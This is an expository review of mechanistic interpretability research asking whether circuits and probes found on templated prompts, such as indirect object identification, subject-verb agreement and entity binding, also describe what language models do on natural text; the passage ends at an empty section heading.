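# Whether mechanisms found on templated prompts transfer to natural text

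## Templated prompts, natural text and what transfer would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network take part in a behavior, what information those parts carry, and what procedure they perform together. Researchers who work on language models usually investigate one narrow behavior at a time. They mostly elicit it with templated prompts, which they make by filling the slots of a fixed sentence frame with different words. Natural text, which people write for their own purposes, seldom repeats a frame like this. It is therefore an open question how far explanations found on templates also describe what a model does with an email, a news story or a novel.

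The next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" should be "Mary". A scene in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* contains a similar sentence. Jane Bennet and her sister Elizabeth are alone, discussing their younger sister Lydia's elopement, and Jane has a letter from Lydia: "Jane then took it from her pocket-book, and gave it to Elizabeth." If the last word is removed, the task is the same as in the prompt, because one person hands something to another and the missing word names the recipient.

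The two texts differ in almost every other way. The template names both candidates in its opening clause and names the giver twice. In the novel, the narrator last mentions Elizabeth before a run of more than a dozen speeches, most of them unattributed, and Colonel Forster, Denny, Wickham, Kitty and Lydia all come up in the meantime. A good model may well continue both texts correctly, and it may even have memorized such a famous book. Its correct answers would not show whether it used the same mechanism both times.

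### The task

Researchers call the task in the templated prompt indirect object identification, or IOI. A prompt names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to supply the other. The names follow one of two patterns, ABBA or BABA, where A is the recipient and B is the giver. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to Mary" is ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives the BABA version, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to Mary", which has the same answer. A model that repeated the first name in the prompt would do well on ABBA prompts but fail on every BABA one, which is a good reason to use both.

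*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), made this a standard task. They wrote fifteen frames in BABA order, added ABBA versions, and filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of common places and objects. They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and researchers say that it attends to the positions it draws on.

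A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

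### How researchers look inside a model

A circuit is a small set of connected components that is said to produce a given behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a circuit of one attention head connected to a later neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize".

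Researchers look for such a mechanism in a real model by intervening on its activations, the numbers that its components output on a particular input. The most common method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the overwritten component carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each component.

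The choice of the two prompts decides what patching can find. Both of these are in English and both state a location, so patching a component that handles only those shared facts has no visible effect. Had the other prompt been the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would have located where the model stores the language of the text. In the IOI task, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the roles, and patching then finds components that track who the recipient is. Replacing it with "Alice" leaves no repeated name, and patching then finds components that respond to repetition itself. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) sets out mathematically which interactions between two parts of a model are missed when a researcher patches one part at a time.

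Ablation is blunter, since it removes a component's contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with an average over many prompts. Suppose a head outputs "Mary" on one prompt and "Tom" on another. Its average output over hundreds of prompts still indicates a name but favors no particular one. Mean ablation therefore removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they share, which matters a good deal for templates.

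Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can ablate everything else and see how much of the behavior survives. That is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest of the model held at values from a contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75.

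A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of "The key next to the cabinets" is singular or plural. Probing involves no intervention on the model, so a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six language models on IOI prompts and found that a single direction in the activations at the position of the repeated name was enough to decode the answer. However, shifting the activations along that direction alone did not reliably change the answer.

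Many researchers compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number of distinct components across both. If one prompt format yields heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another yields heads 3, 4 and 5, the circuits share two of five heads, so the index is 0.4.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small solves the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They attributed this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behavior of a language model from end to end.

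Three of the classes perform the main steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. The S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) at the final word, "to", use that signal to steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two further classes, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, detect the repetition by a second route. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until researchers ablate the regular ones.

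When the team ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. That figure depends on the ablation method. The team replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts that have three different names, where no name repeats and nobody is the obvious recipient. They computed these averages separately for each template, so the ablation preserved whatever a template's prompts have in common, including the grammar of the sentence. The 26 heads in the circuit explain how the model picks between two names once the sentence calls for a recipient, but not how it recognizes that a recipient is needed, which may be a large part of the task in natural text.

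The paper also reports other gaps. A search for the sets of heads most damaging to its account found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The paper also tests a small departure from the template, inserting an ordinary sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the moment when John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so discarding the duplicated names leaves none to predict. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on these prompts, against 0.7% on the originals. When the extra sentence was about the giver instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. On the harder prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the paper's analysis did not cover.

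The drop in accuracy supports the proposed procedure, because the model fails roughly where the procedure would. It also raises doubt that the procedure alone could explain the model's predictions in a novel. In the Bennet sisters' conversation, before the letter changes hands, Elizabeth's name occurs twice and Kitty's is the only first name that occurs just once. Applied literally, the three steps would give the letter to Kitty, who is not in the room. A model that writes "Elizabeth" must be doing something other than these steps, or something in addition to them.

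### Why researchers use templates anyway

Templates make it easy to tell whether the model is right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, uses IOI partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success simple to score, while names, places, objects and syntax vary in controlled ways. In natural text, Austen could as easily have written that Jane gave the letter "to her" or "to her sister" as "to Elizabeth", and a test that accepted only "Elizabeth" would mark a sensible continuation wrong.

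Templated prompts also keep token positions aligned. A researcher who patches an activation at the tenth token needs that token to play the same role in both prompts, and an average over prompts means little if the position holds a name in one and a verb in another. Wang and colleagues used only single-token words because a two-token name would shift every later token by one position.

Controlling word frequency and prompt length also matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a simple copying task fixed and varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. An automated search found visibly different circuits for rare and common tokens, yet further tests gave no reliable evidence that the model computed anything differently. Natural text uses rarer and more varied words than most templates do, so a researcher who doesn't control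 for frequency could easily mistake a difference in circuits for a difference in mechanism.

This control puts external validity at risk, which is the degree to which a finding holds beyond the cases studied. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the problem in terms of samples and populations, and points to cognitive science, where researchers long drew conclusions about people in general from English speakers in Western, industrialized countries. Trott is mainly concerned with generalizing from one model to another, but the reasoning applies equally to prompts. The prompts are the sample, and the population is whatever text the model processes in use. The fifteen IOI frames are not a representative sample of English sentences about giving, since they all introduce two people joined by "and" and break off after "to".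 A result can be correct for such prompts without being evidence about other text, and Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about activation patching in general. Testing on new templates only partly addresses the problem. Schiffman traced IOI to small sets of directions at two token positions, in six models from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the result held for unseen names and sentence frames, but the test sentences were still templated.

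### Four things that could transfer

The claim that a mechanism transfers from templates to natural text could mean that the model still gives the right answer, that the same components matter, that the model represents the same variable in the same directions, or that it carries out the same procedure. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence and can be true without the next one being true.

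The easiest claim to check is that the model still gives the right answer, though the result depends on how answers are scored. Wang and colleagues checked only which of two names scored higher. Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small produce its own next word on their version of the task, and it was right 92% of the time. A right answer is also weak evidence about which components produced it. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A model might rely on such substitutes on unfamiliar text even without ablation. Recent findings on subject–verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are", are mixed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit that carries over to other templates and to naturalistic sentences, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit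 Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that two groups of agreement templates give almost entirely separate circuits in GPT-2 small.

The same components can matter on two kinds of text while carrying different information. The original IOI study includes an example of this, the Induction Heads in GPT-2 small. On repeated sequences of random tokens, these heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. In the IOI task, their output provides the S-Inhibition Heads with the position of the first "John". Ablation would show that the heads are important in both settings, and a researcher who compared only lists of heads would count that as transfer.

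A model represents a variable in a direction if, treating each activation as a point in a space with many dimensions, moving the point that way changes that one property. In Schiffman's work on agreement, for example, reversing activations along one axis on the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. A representation could transfer from templates to natural text even if the procedure did not. Suppose a model marks Jane as the giver in the novel along the same direction that marks John as the giver in the templates. A probe trained on the templates would then identify her correctly, but the model might still arrive at "Elizabeth" by keeping track of who is in the conversation, with no step that discards repeated names.

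The reverse implication also fails, because the same procedure can run on different components. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that their different-looking circuits performed the same computation. Schiffman trained three small models separately on one artificial task and found that they did the same computation in directions nearly perpendicular to one another. So a low Jaccard index is weak evidence of a different procedure. Transfer tests are more informative, but their results can also be ambiguous. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), two circuits from variants of a single task were each faithful on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. This is a substantial failure of the components to transfer, but the model may have followed either a different procedure on each variant or the same procedure with different heads.

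## The case that template findings hold in natural text

GPT-2 small finished training about three years before anyone wrote the IOI templates. Its training data probably contained very few sentences of that form, so it is very unlikely to have developed attention heads specifically for them. The model learned whatever mechanism it uses on these prompts from other text.

The simplest reason to expect template findings to hold generally is that training should favor general procedures. A model has a limited number of components, and training adjusts all of them to reduce prediction errors across an enormous variety of text. A component that helps with thousands of kinds of sentence reduces those errors far more than one that helps with a single template. On this view, the mechanism already exists in the model, and the template makes it easier to find by providing an input where one general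 procedure determines the answer and everything else stays constant.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a more specific version of the argument in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. A model processes text from left to right without knowing what will come next. If a story mentions that Bob filled a bottle with beer, the model may later need to say what is in the bottle, what Bob thinks is in it, or where the beer went. Working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful, so they suggest it would be more useful to store each fact with a label that the model can use to retrieve it later. This reasoning applies whether or not the story follows a template.

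Some mechanisms found on templates have parts with wider uses. The Induction Heads in the IOI circuit, for instance, also continue repeated sequences of random tokens. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a similar case, using prompts like "The war lasted from 1779 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 79. Patching one small group of directions had the largest effect on these prompts, and passages of more natural text produced similar activations in the same directions. The common feature was mostly the output of induction, the kind of copying that Induction Heads do. Similar activations are weaker evidence than the interventions that the stronger studies use.

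### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

The most direct evidence concerns the choice between "is" and "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues searched for a circuit on one template and then measured its effect on sentences from Wikipedia. They studied Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released for this kind of work. The prompts come in minimal pairs such as "The guard near the doctors", which needs a singular verb to match "guard", and "The guards near the doctors", which needs a plural one. The second noun can be singular or plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often fail.

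The circuit consists of one attention head and 18 of the about 131,000 neurons in Pythia-1b. A neuron here is a single unit in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. The team ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much each one favors the right verb form, added a few that another method had picked out, and removed three that made almost no difference. Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject, where they activate strongly on plural nouns and hardly at all on singular ones. The attention head carries this signal to the last token before the verb, where three neurons push toward the right verb form and five push against it.

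Yao and colleagues evaluate the circuit with two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Both use the agreement gap, G, which is the natural log of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, averaged over many sentences. On the original template, G is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

Necessity is the share of this gap that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit:

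necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

Replacing the activations of the 18 neurons and the head with their averages reduces the gap to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%.

For sufficiency, the team leaves the rest of the model alone and gives the circuit the activations it has on the partner sentence. The model is still reading about one guard, but the circuit's activations come from the sentence about several. If the circuit controls the choice of verb, the preference should reverse:

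sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

G_partner is the gap for the same two verbs, in the same order, when the model reads the partner sentence. On the template, G_partner is −3.48. Swapping only the circuit's activations moves the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to that value. Intervening on all the neurons along the same route, about 6,000 times as many as in the circuit, raises the two scores only to 83% and 88%.

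The team then kept the same neurons and the same head and measured them on other sentences.

| Sentences | Example, up to the verb | Pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 192 | 76% | 80% |
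| No second noun | The guard | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | The origins of Imagism | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The scores on WikiText are within five points of those on the template where the team found the circuit. This is better evidence than a list of shared components would be, because sufficiency depends on what information the components carry. These 18 neurons and this head carry information that the model uses to determine whether the subject is plural, both in encyclopedia text and in sentences about guards.

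The information also transfers between templates. When the team took the circuit's activations from a sentence like "The guards that liked the doctor" and inserted them into one like "The guard near the doctors", the verb changed as predicted, with a sufficiency of 97%. Activations from the shortest template, just "The guards", worked less well, with a sufficiency of 59%. In the WikiText test, both sentences in each swap came from the same pair.

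The circuit's training history also fits the general argument. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b already got 99% of the minimal pairs right. Reaching 50% on both scores took about 555 neurons at the subject at that point, but only about 31 by the end of training. Yao and colleagues see a parallel with networks that first memorize their training examples and later replace memorization with a compact general rule. This remains an analogy, because they did not test whether the early, diffuse circuit generalized worse than the later one.

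#### How natural the WikiText sentences are

Wikipedia text doesn't come in minimal pairs, so the team took 80 sentence openings, half with plural subjects and half with singular ones, and wrote a partner for each by hand. For example, "The origins of Imagism are" became "The origin of Imagism is". They changed past-tense verbs to the present and used only subjects and verbs that are single tokens. Some of the partners are phrases that few people would write, such as "The numbers of pilots licensed by the CAA".

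The selection of prompts matters more than these edits. All 80 openings start with "The", followed immediately by the subject, and most continue with a prepositional phrase, as the template does. The vocabulary is much more varied and some phrases are long ("The levels of ionizing radiation on Io, Europa, and Ganymede"), but the sentence structure is largely the same. Each prompt is also a single opening without the preceding paragraph. The test therefore shows that the circuit works on natural words and phrases, but it provides little evidence about pronouns, questions or subjects in the middle of a long sentence.

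Variations on the template partly fill this gap. Sufficiency stays at 81% when the sentence starts with "Apparently" and 85% when it starts with "At the office", though both shift the subject's position. It is 82% with unfamiliar subject nouns and 85% with unfamiliar verbs. But adding an adverb just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cuts sufficiency to 42%. On these sentences, the swap reduces the original verb's lead from 3.70 to 0.56 but does not reverse it.

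Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons near the output may work only when the preceding word ends a noun phrase. The model still handles agreement after "often", so other components presumably take over the last step. Some of these test sentences are slightly odd because English usually puts the adverb after "is". But with most verbs the adverb comes first, as in "The roads in the valley often flood". None of the 80 WikiText openings ends in an adverb like "often", so the 82% there is not evidence against this failure.

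### Probes that learn from templates and read stories

Agreement depends on one property of one noun. It is harder to tell whether a template can reveal how a model represents who did what in a whole passage. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that extract simple facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from a model's activations. They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

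Every passage in their study describes two people, each with a country, a favorite food and an occupation. The researchers drew these facts at random and presented the same six facts in three forms. The first is a template, which begins "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan" and lists their favorite foods (apples and salmon) and occupations (secretary and cleaner) in the same style. The second is a one-paragraph story that GPT-3.5 wrote from the facts. It begins "Carol lived in the picturesque countryside of Italy", conveys the apples through orchards and juicy red fruit, and often uses "She" instead of the name. The third is GPT-3.5's Spanish translation of the story, in which Carol "vivía en el pintoresco campo de Italia".

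#### Finding the words

The first component is a set of four domain probes, for names, countries, foods and occupations. At each token, the country probe compares the model's activation with a direction for each of 16 countries. It outputs the country with the highest score, or nothing if every score is below a threshold. The researchers computed the direction for Italy, for example, by averaging activations at the word "Italy" in the templates and subtracting the average over all the countries. They read the activations at layer 20 of 40, after a separate analysis had shown that the middle layers were the most informative.

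These probes can find Carol, Samuel, Italy and Japan in a passage, but they can't tell who lives where. That requires binding.

#### Finding who goes with what

Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had suggested that an activation is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the word and one for the entity it belongs to:

activation at "Carol" ≈ (Carol) + (name, person 1)

activation at "Italy" ≈ (Italy) + (attribute, person 1)

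Swapping Carol's and Samuel's second parts makes the model answer as if they had exchanged countries. The later study aimed to find the binding subspace, the small set of directions in which these second parts lie, and to work out which name vector matches which attribute vector.

The method starts with a passage like "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." The researchers move the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and its average probability for the right answer should be about 0.5. Next they nudge John's activation in some direction x and Spain's in some direction y, with opposite nudges for Mary and Singapore. If x and y match, the model should begin to associate John with Spain again. Calling the average probability of the right answer F, the assumption is roughly that

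F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

where H is a matrix that specifies how strongly each direction for names interacts with each direction for countries. H consists of the second derivatives of F with respect to x and y, which is why Feng and colleagues call this a Hessian-based method. They keep the 50 strongest of the 5,120 dimensions and use them to calculate a similarity between any two activations.

The researchers used derivatives because a method that learns only from labeled examples finds only the binding vectors that occur in those examples. The Hessian measures how the model would respond to directions that the templates never produce, so it might also work on other text. The researchers computed the 50 dimensions from passages about two people, yet swapping activations within those dimensions switched the bindings of the second and third people in three-person templates. A standard method that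 learns the subspace from examples failed on that swap.

In the last step, the algorithm collects the names and attributes that the domain probes detected, matches each attribute to the name with the most similar binding, and outputs each pair as a fact. In the example, it should match Italy to Carol in all three versions of the passage.

#### How well the probes transfer

The researchers scored the probes on each passage in two ways. The Jaccard index, applied here to facts instead of components, is 0.83 when the probes find five of the six facts and add no false ones. Exact match counts only passages where the probes find all six and add no false ones. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model direct questions such as "What is the occupation of John?"

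| Passages | Probes: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Questions: Jaccard | Questions: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 97% | 1.00 | 100% |
| English stories | 0.90 | 55% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 | 40% |

The Jaccard scores are impressive for probes whose directions come entirely from English templates. They also depend on the binding subspace. With 50 random dimensions instead, the score on English stories falls to 0.32, about what an algorithm would get by finding every attribute and giving them all to one person. However, the exact-match scores show that the probes got something wrong in nearly half of the English stories and about three quarters of the Spanish ones.

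Many of these errors are failures to recognize words. The food probe found the right foods in 85% of the English stories and 58% of the Spanish ones, compared with 100% of the templates. If the four domain probes failed independently, all four would be right in about 68% of the English stories, so word recognition alone could explain most of the drop to 55%. The overall score therefore seems to understate how well binding transfers.

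The researchers chose the thresholds for the domain probes using separate samples of the rewritten and translated passages, so describing the probes as trained on templates overstates the transfer. The probes also have trouble with word order. When a passage introduces Alice and Bob and then locates "the latter" before "the former", they get everything right only 44% of the time. Guessing each binding at random would give 25%, and matching people to countries in order of mention would give 0%, so the subspace seems to mix real binding with order. On a related construction, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", the questioning method failed badly too, which suggests that the problem is partly in the model.

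Moreover, Feng and colleagues only read information out of the model on the stories. Their interventions, which show that the model uses these directions, were all on templates. There is some indirect evidence that the probes do more than reflect the model's answers. When Feng and colleagues added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the English stories, the Jaccard index for direct questions fell to 0.48, but the probes' index stayed at 0.90. This makes the approach attractive in practice, since probes that need only simple training data could help monitor a model whose answers are unreliable.

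### Belief tracking in model-written stories

Prakash and colleagues looked for the stored labels that their argument predicts. They wrote template stories in which, for example, "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer" and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They then asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. They ran their main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found similar results in two other models.

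They propose that the model first gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which indicates whether it is the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup alongside the ID of the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the end of the prompt. Attention then matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's ID, "second drink". The model uses that ID to retrieve the word "coffee" itself. They call each of these two retrievals a lookback, because a later token looks back to an earlier one that holds a matching label.

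In one experiment, the original story has beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the final token from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56 of 80, the model answered "tea", as one would expect if the activation already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story, so the copied activation must have represented something like "the first drink".

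To test whether this mechanism operates outside their template, the team used BigToM, a set of test stories from *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* by Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023). In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others, and the model has to say which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher. GPT-4 wrote the stories from a fixed outline, with one sentence for each part: the setting, what the character wants, does and believes, what changes, and whether the character notices. The language is naturalistic and the subjects vary widely (another story involves a pearl diver and an octopus), but the stories still follow a template.

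Several of the experiments gave similar results on BigToM. In one, the original answer was "almond milk", the second of the two possibilities in Noor's story. The researchers copied in the final activation from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", came first. When they did this between layers 33 and 51, almost the same range as before, the model switched to "oat milk", the first possibility in Noor's story. This is hard to explain without something like an ordering ID, because the two stories have almost nothing else in common. Results also broadly matched the originals in experiments on the ID of the character in the question, on the retrieval of the answer itself, and on whether one character sees what another does.

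The replication leaves out the central part of the binding step. Prakash and colleagues did not repeat on BigToM the experiments that located the character and object IDs at their own words in the story, or those that found copies of these IDs stored with the drink. Both require pairs of stories in which two characters perform parallel actions in swapped order, which BigToM lacks. The results are therefore good evidence that the model looks up answers by position in BigToM stories, but it could be storing the links between characters, objects and states in some other way.

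Where the team could compare the restaurant stories with BigToM, they found that the model represents an ID in significantly different subspaces in the two sets. The procedure appears to transfer, but a probe trained on the restaurant stories would probably not work on BigToM. Feng and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with binding directions that carried over to rewritten text. The difference may be due to the models, the tasks or the methods, and neither study can establish which.

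### Smaller tests of transfer

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on templated messages to tell whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. In each template, the sender shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The two versions end with the same words, but the one asking for criticism begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". The probe correctly classified all 23 messages in a hand-written set, including "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". Shifting the model's activations along a direction learned from the templates also stopped the model from offering unwanted feedback on such messages.

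This is weak support, as Kwon acknowledges by calling it a "smoke test". Kwon wrote all 23 messages knowing the two categories, and nobody sent them for a purpose of their own. The probe may also be responding to the words rather than to an inference about the sender. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines several published probing results using static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. These embeddings passed the controls that the original studies had used to rule out such an explanation, including comparisons with keyword classifiers. Kwon's templates have a similar control, a classifier that only counts words and does no better than chance on new phrasings. But such a classifier can't use the similarity in meaning between "flaws" and "weaknesses", which word embeddings capture.

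*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested a probe on ordinary Wikipedia text, without hand-made partners. The probe was trained to separate two classes of words, using words that the model read in isolation. On Llama-2-7B, it ranked a word from one class above a word from the other 91% of the time in WikiText sentences, compared with 94% for isolated words. The gap was similarly small in all 12 models. The match holds in the early layers, where the models are still processing individual words, and declines in later layers, where context has had more influence.

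### Why the evidence may not generalize

Among these studies, those with more natural text test simpler properties. The studies of the word probe and the agreement circuit use real Wikipedia sentences, but they concern a single word. The studies of binding and belief cover relations between several people and things, but GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the test stories from a list of facts or a fixed outline. None of these studies shows that a mechanism for such relations carries over to text that people wrote for their own purposes.

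Agreement is also about as favorable a case as one could choose. Few English grammatical rules apply so often with so few exceptions, and the model has only two forms to choose between. If training favors general procedures anywhere, it should do so here, and Pythia-1b learned this one within the first 2% of training. A model gets far less practice at working out who received a letter, and it has many more clues to combine, such as who is in the room, who has just spoken and who would want to read it. Success on agreement is therefore limited evidence about a task like IOI. Even the agreement mechanism doesn't always transfer between templates, as the separate circuits in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* show.

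The general argument about training also has a gap, because training keeps narrow shortcuts too if they reduce errors on text that is common enough. Recipes, sports results, legal notices and exam questions follow rigid formats and are very common, so a model could well devote components to them. Also, if several general procedures contribute to an answer in ordinary text, researchers using a template that holds all but one constant will describe that one accurately but won't learn how much it matters.

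The rewritten stories are also limited because they keep the closed world of the templates. Each describes two people with common English first names, and the probes can only choose from 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. GPT-3.5 was told to include all six facts, so a story is likely to state each one fairly plainly. With three people, the similarity scores no longer clearly separate the second from the third, and passages with many entities raise further problems. The Bennet sisters' conversation brings in far more than three people, including Wickham, who is not on any of the lists.

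## The case that each prompt format uses its own circuit

To challenge the view that one circuit handles a task across prompt formats, a researcher can write two templates that ask for the same thing in different words, find a circuit for each, and compare them. If the circuits differ, neither is the model's only way of doing the task, and the one a researcher reports depends on the wording they chose. Natural text differs from any template far more than two templates differ from each other. If each format uses its own circuit, a circuit found on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store" provides very little evidence about how the model handles other kinds of text.

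*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) gave an early hint that format matters. It compared human-written prompts with strings that an algorithm had optimized to elicit correct facts from two of Meta's OPT models. After the name of a place, the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" produced the right continent more often than "belongs to the continent of" did. Prompts of different kinds activated largely different feed-forward neurons, with overlaps of 13 to 26 on a 100-point scale, compared with 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind. However, these figures show only which neurons were active, and nonsense strings differ greatly from both templates and natural text.

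### Separate circuits for agreement

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Their circuits consist of edges, which carry one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has about 30,000 edges, and patching them one at a time would be slow, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output would respond to a tiny change in an activation.

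The estimate starts from a pair of prompts such as "The books on the table" and "The book on the table". The method moves the model's input from the first to the second in 200 small steps by blending the vectors that represent their words. At each step, it multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the gradient at that point. The sum of these products is the edge's conductance:

conductance = Σₖ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

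Here aₖ is the activation at step k, and gₖ is the gradient of the score the team wants to explain. In this example, the score is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs.

The standard method, EAP-IG, instead multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, which can rank edges wrongly. Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, and the score responds one-for-one in the first and third steps but not at all in the second. The edge has raised the score by 2/3, which is its conductance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 1.11, so it would rank this edge above one that had steadily raised the score by 1. When Wu and colleagues drew several batches of prompts from the same template, circuits found with conductance were at least as consistent across batches as those found with EAP-IG,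 and often more consistent.

That consistency makes the next result harder to dismiss. The team scored the edges on each of the 1,000 agreement prompts, which were built from 15 templates, and kept enough edges for the circuits to be reasonably faithful on average. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

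The templates may explain part of this separation, because they don't all pose the same problem. After "The teachers from the schools", the verb has to agree with "teachers", so the circuit needs attention heads to move information from that earlier word. After "The teachers the parent", as in "The teachers the parent likes", the next verb has to agree with "parent", which the model has just read, so in principle the circuit doesn't need attention heads to do this. Both are subject-verb agreement, but it would be unsurprising if a model handled them differently. The separation also doesn't always occur, since the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b transferred to new templates and to Wikipedia sentences.

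Wu and colleagues also, for example, applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to a different prompt, "The teachers the parent". The two prompts' circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gives the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gives it a probability 0.07 higher. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form is more probable by 0.22.

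They interpret this as a circuit that pushes the model in the wrong direction. But their test holds the rest of the model at its values from the contrasting prompt, "The teachers the parents", so a circuit that did nothing would probably also leave the wrong form ahead. The example clearly shows that the circuit fails to transfer, but it may not show that the circuit favors the wrong form. The circuit for the prompt about teachers transferred fairly well to the prompt about senators, where it kept the correct form ahead by 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model.

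#### Other tasks and sparse models

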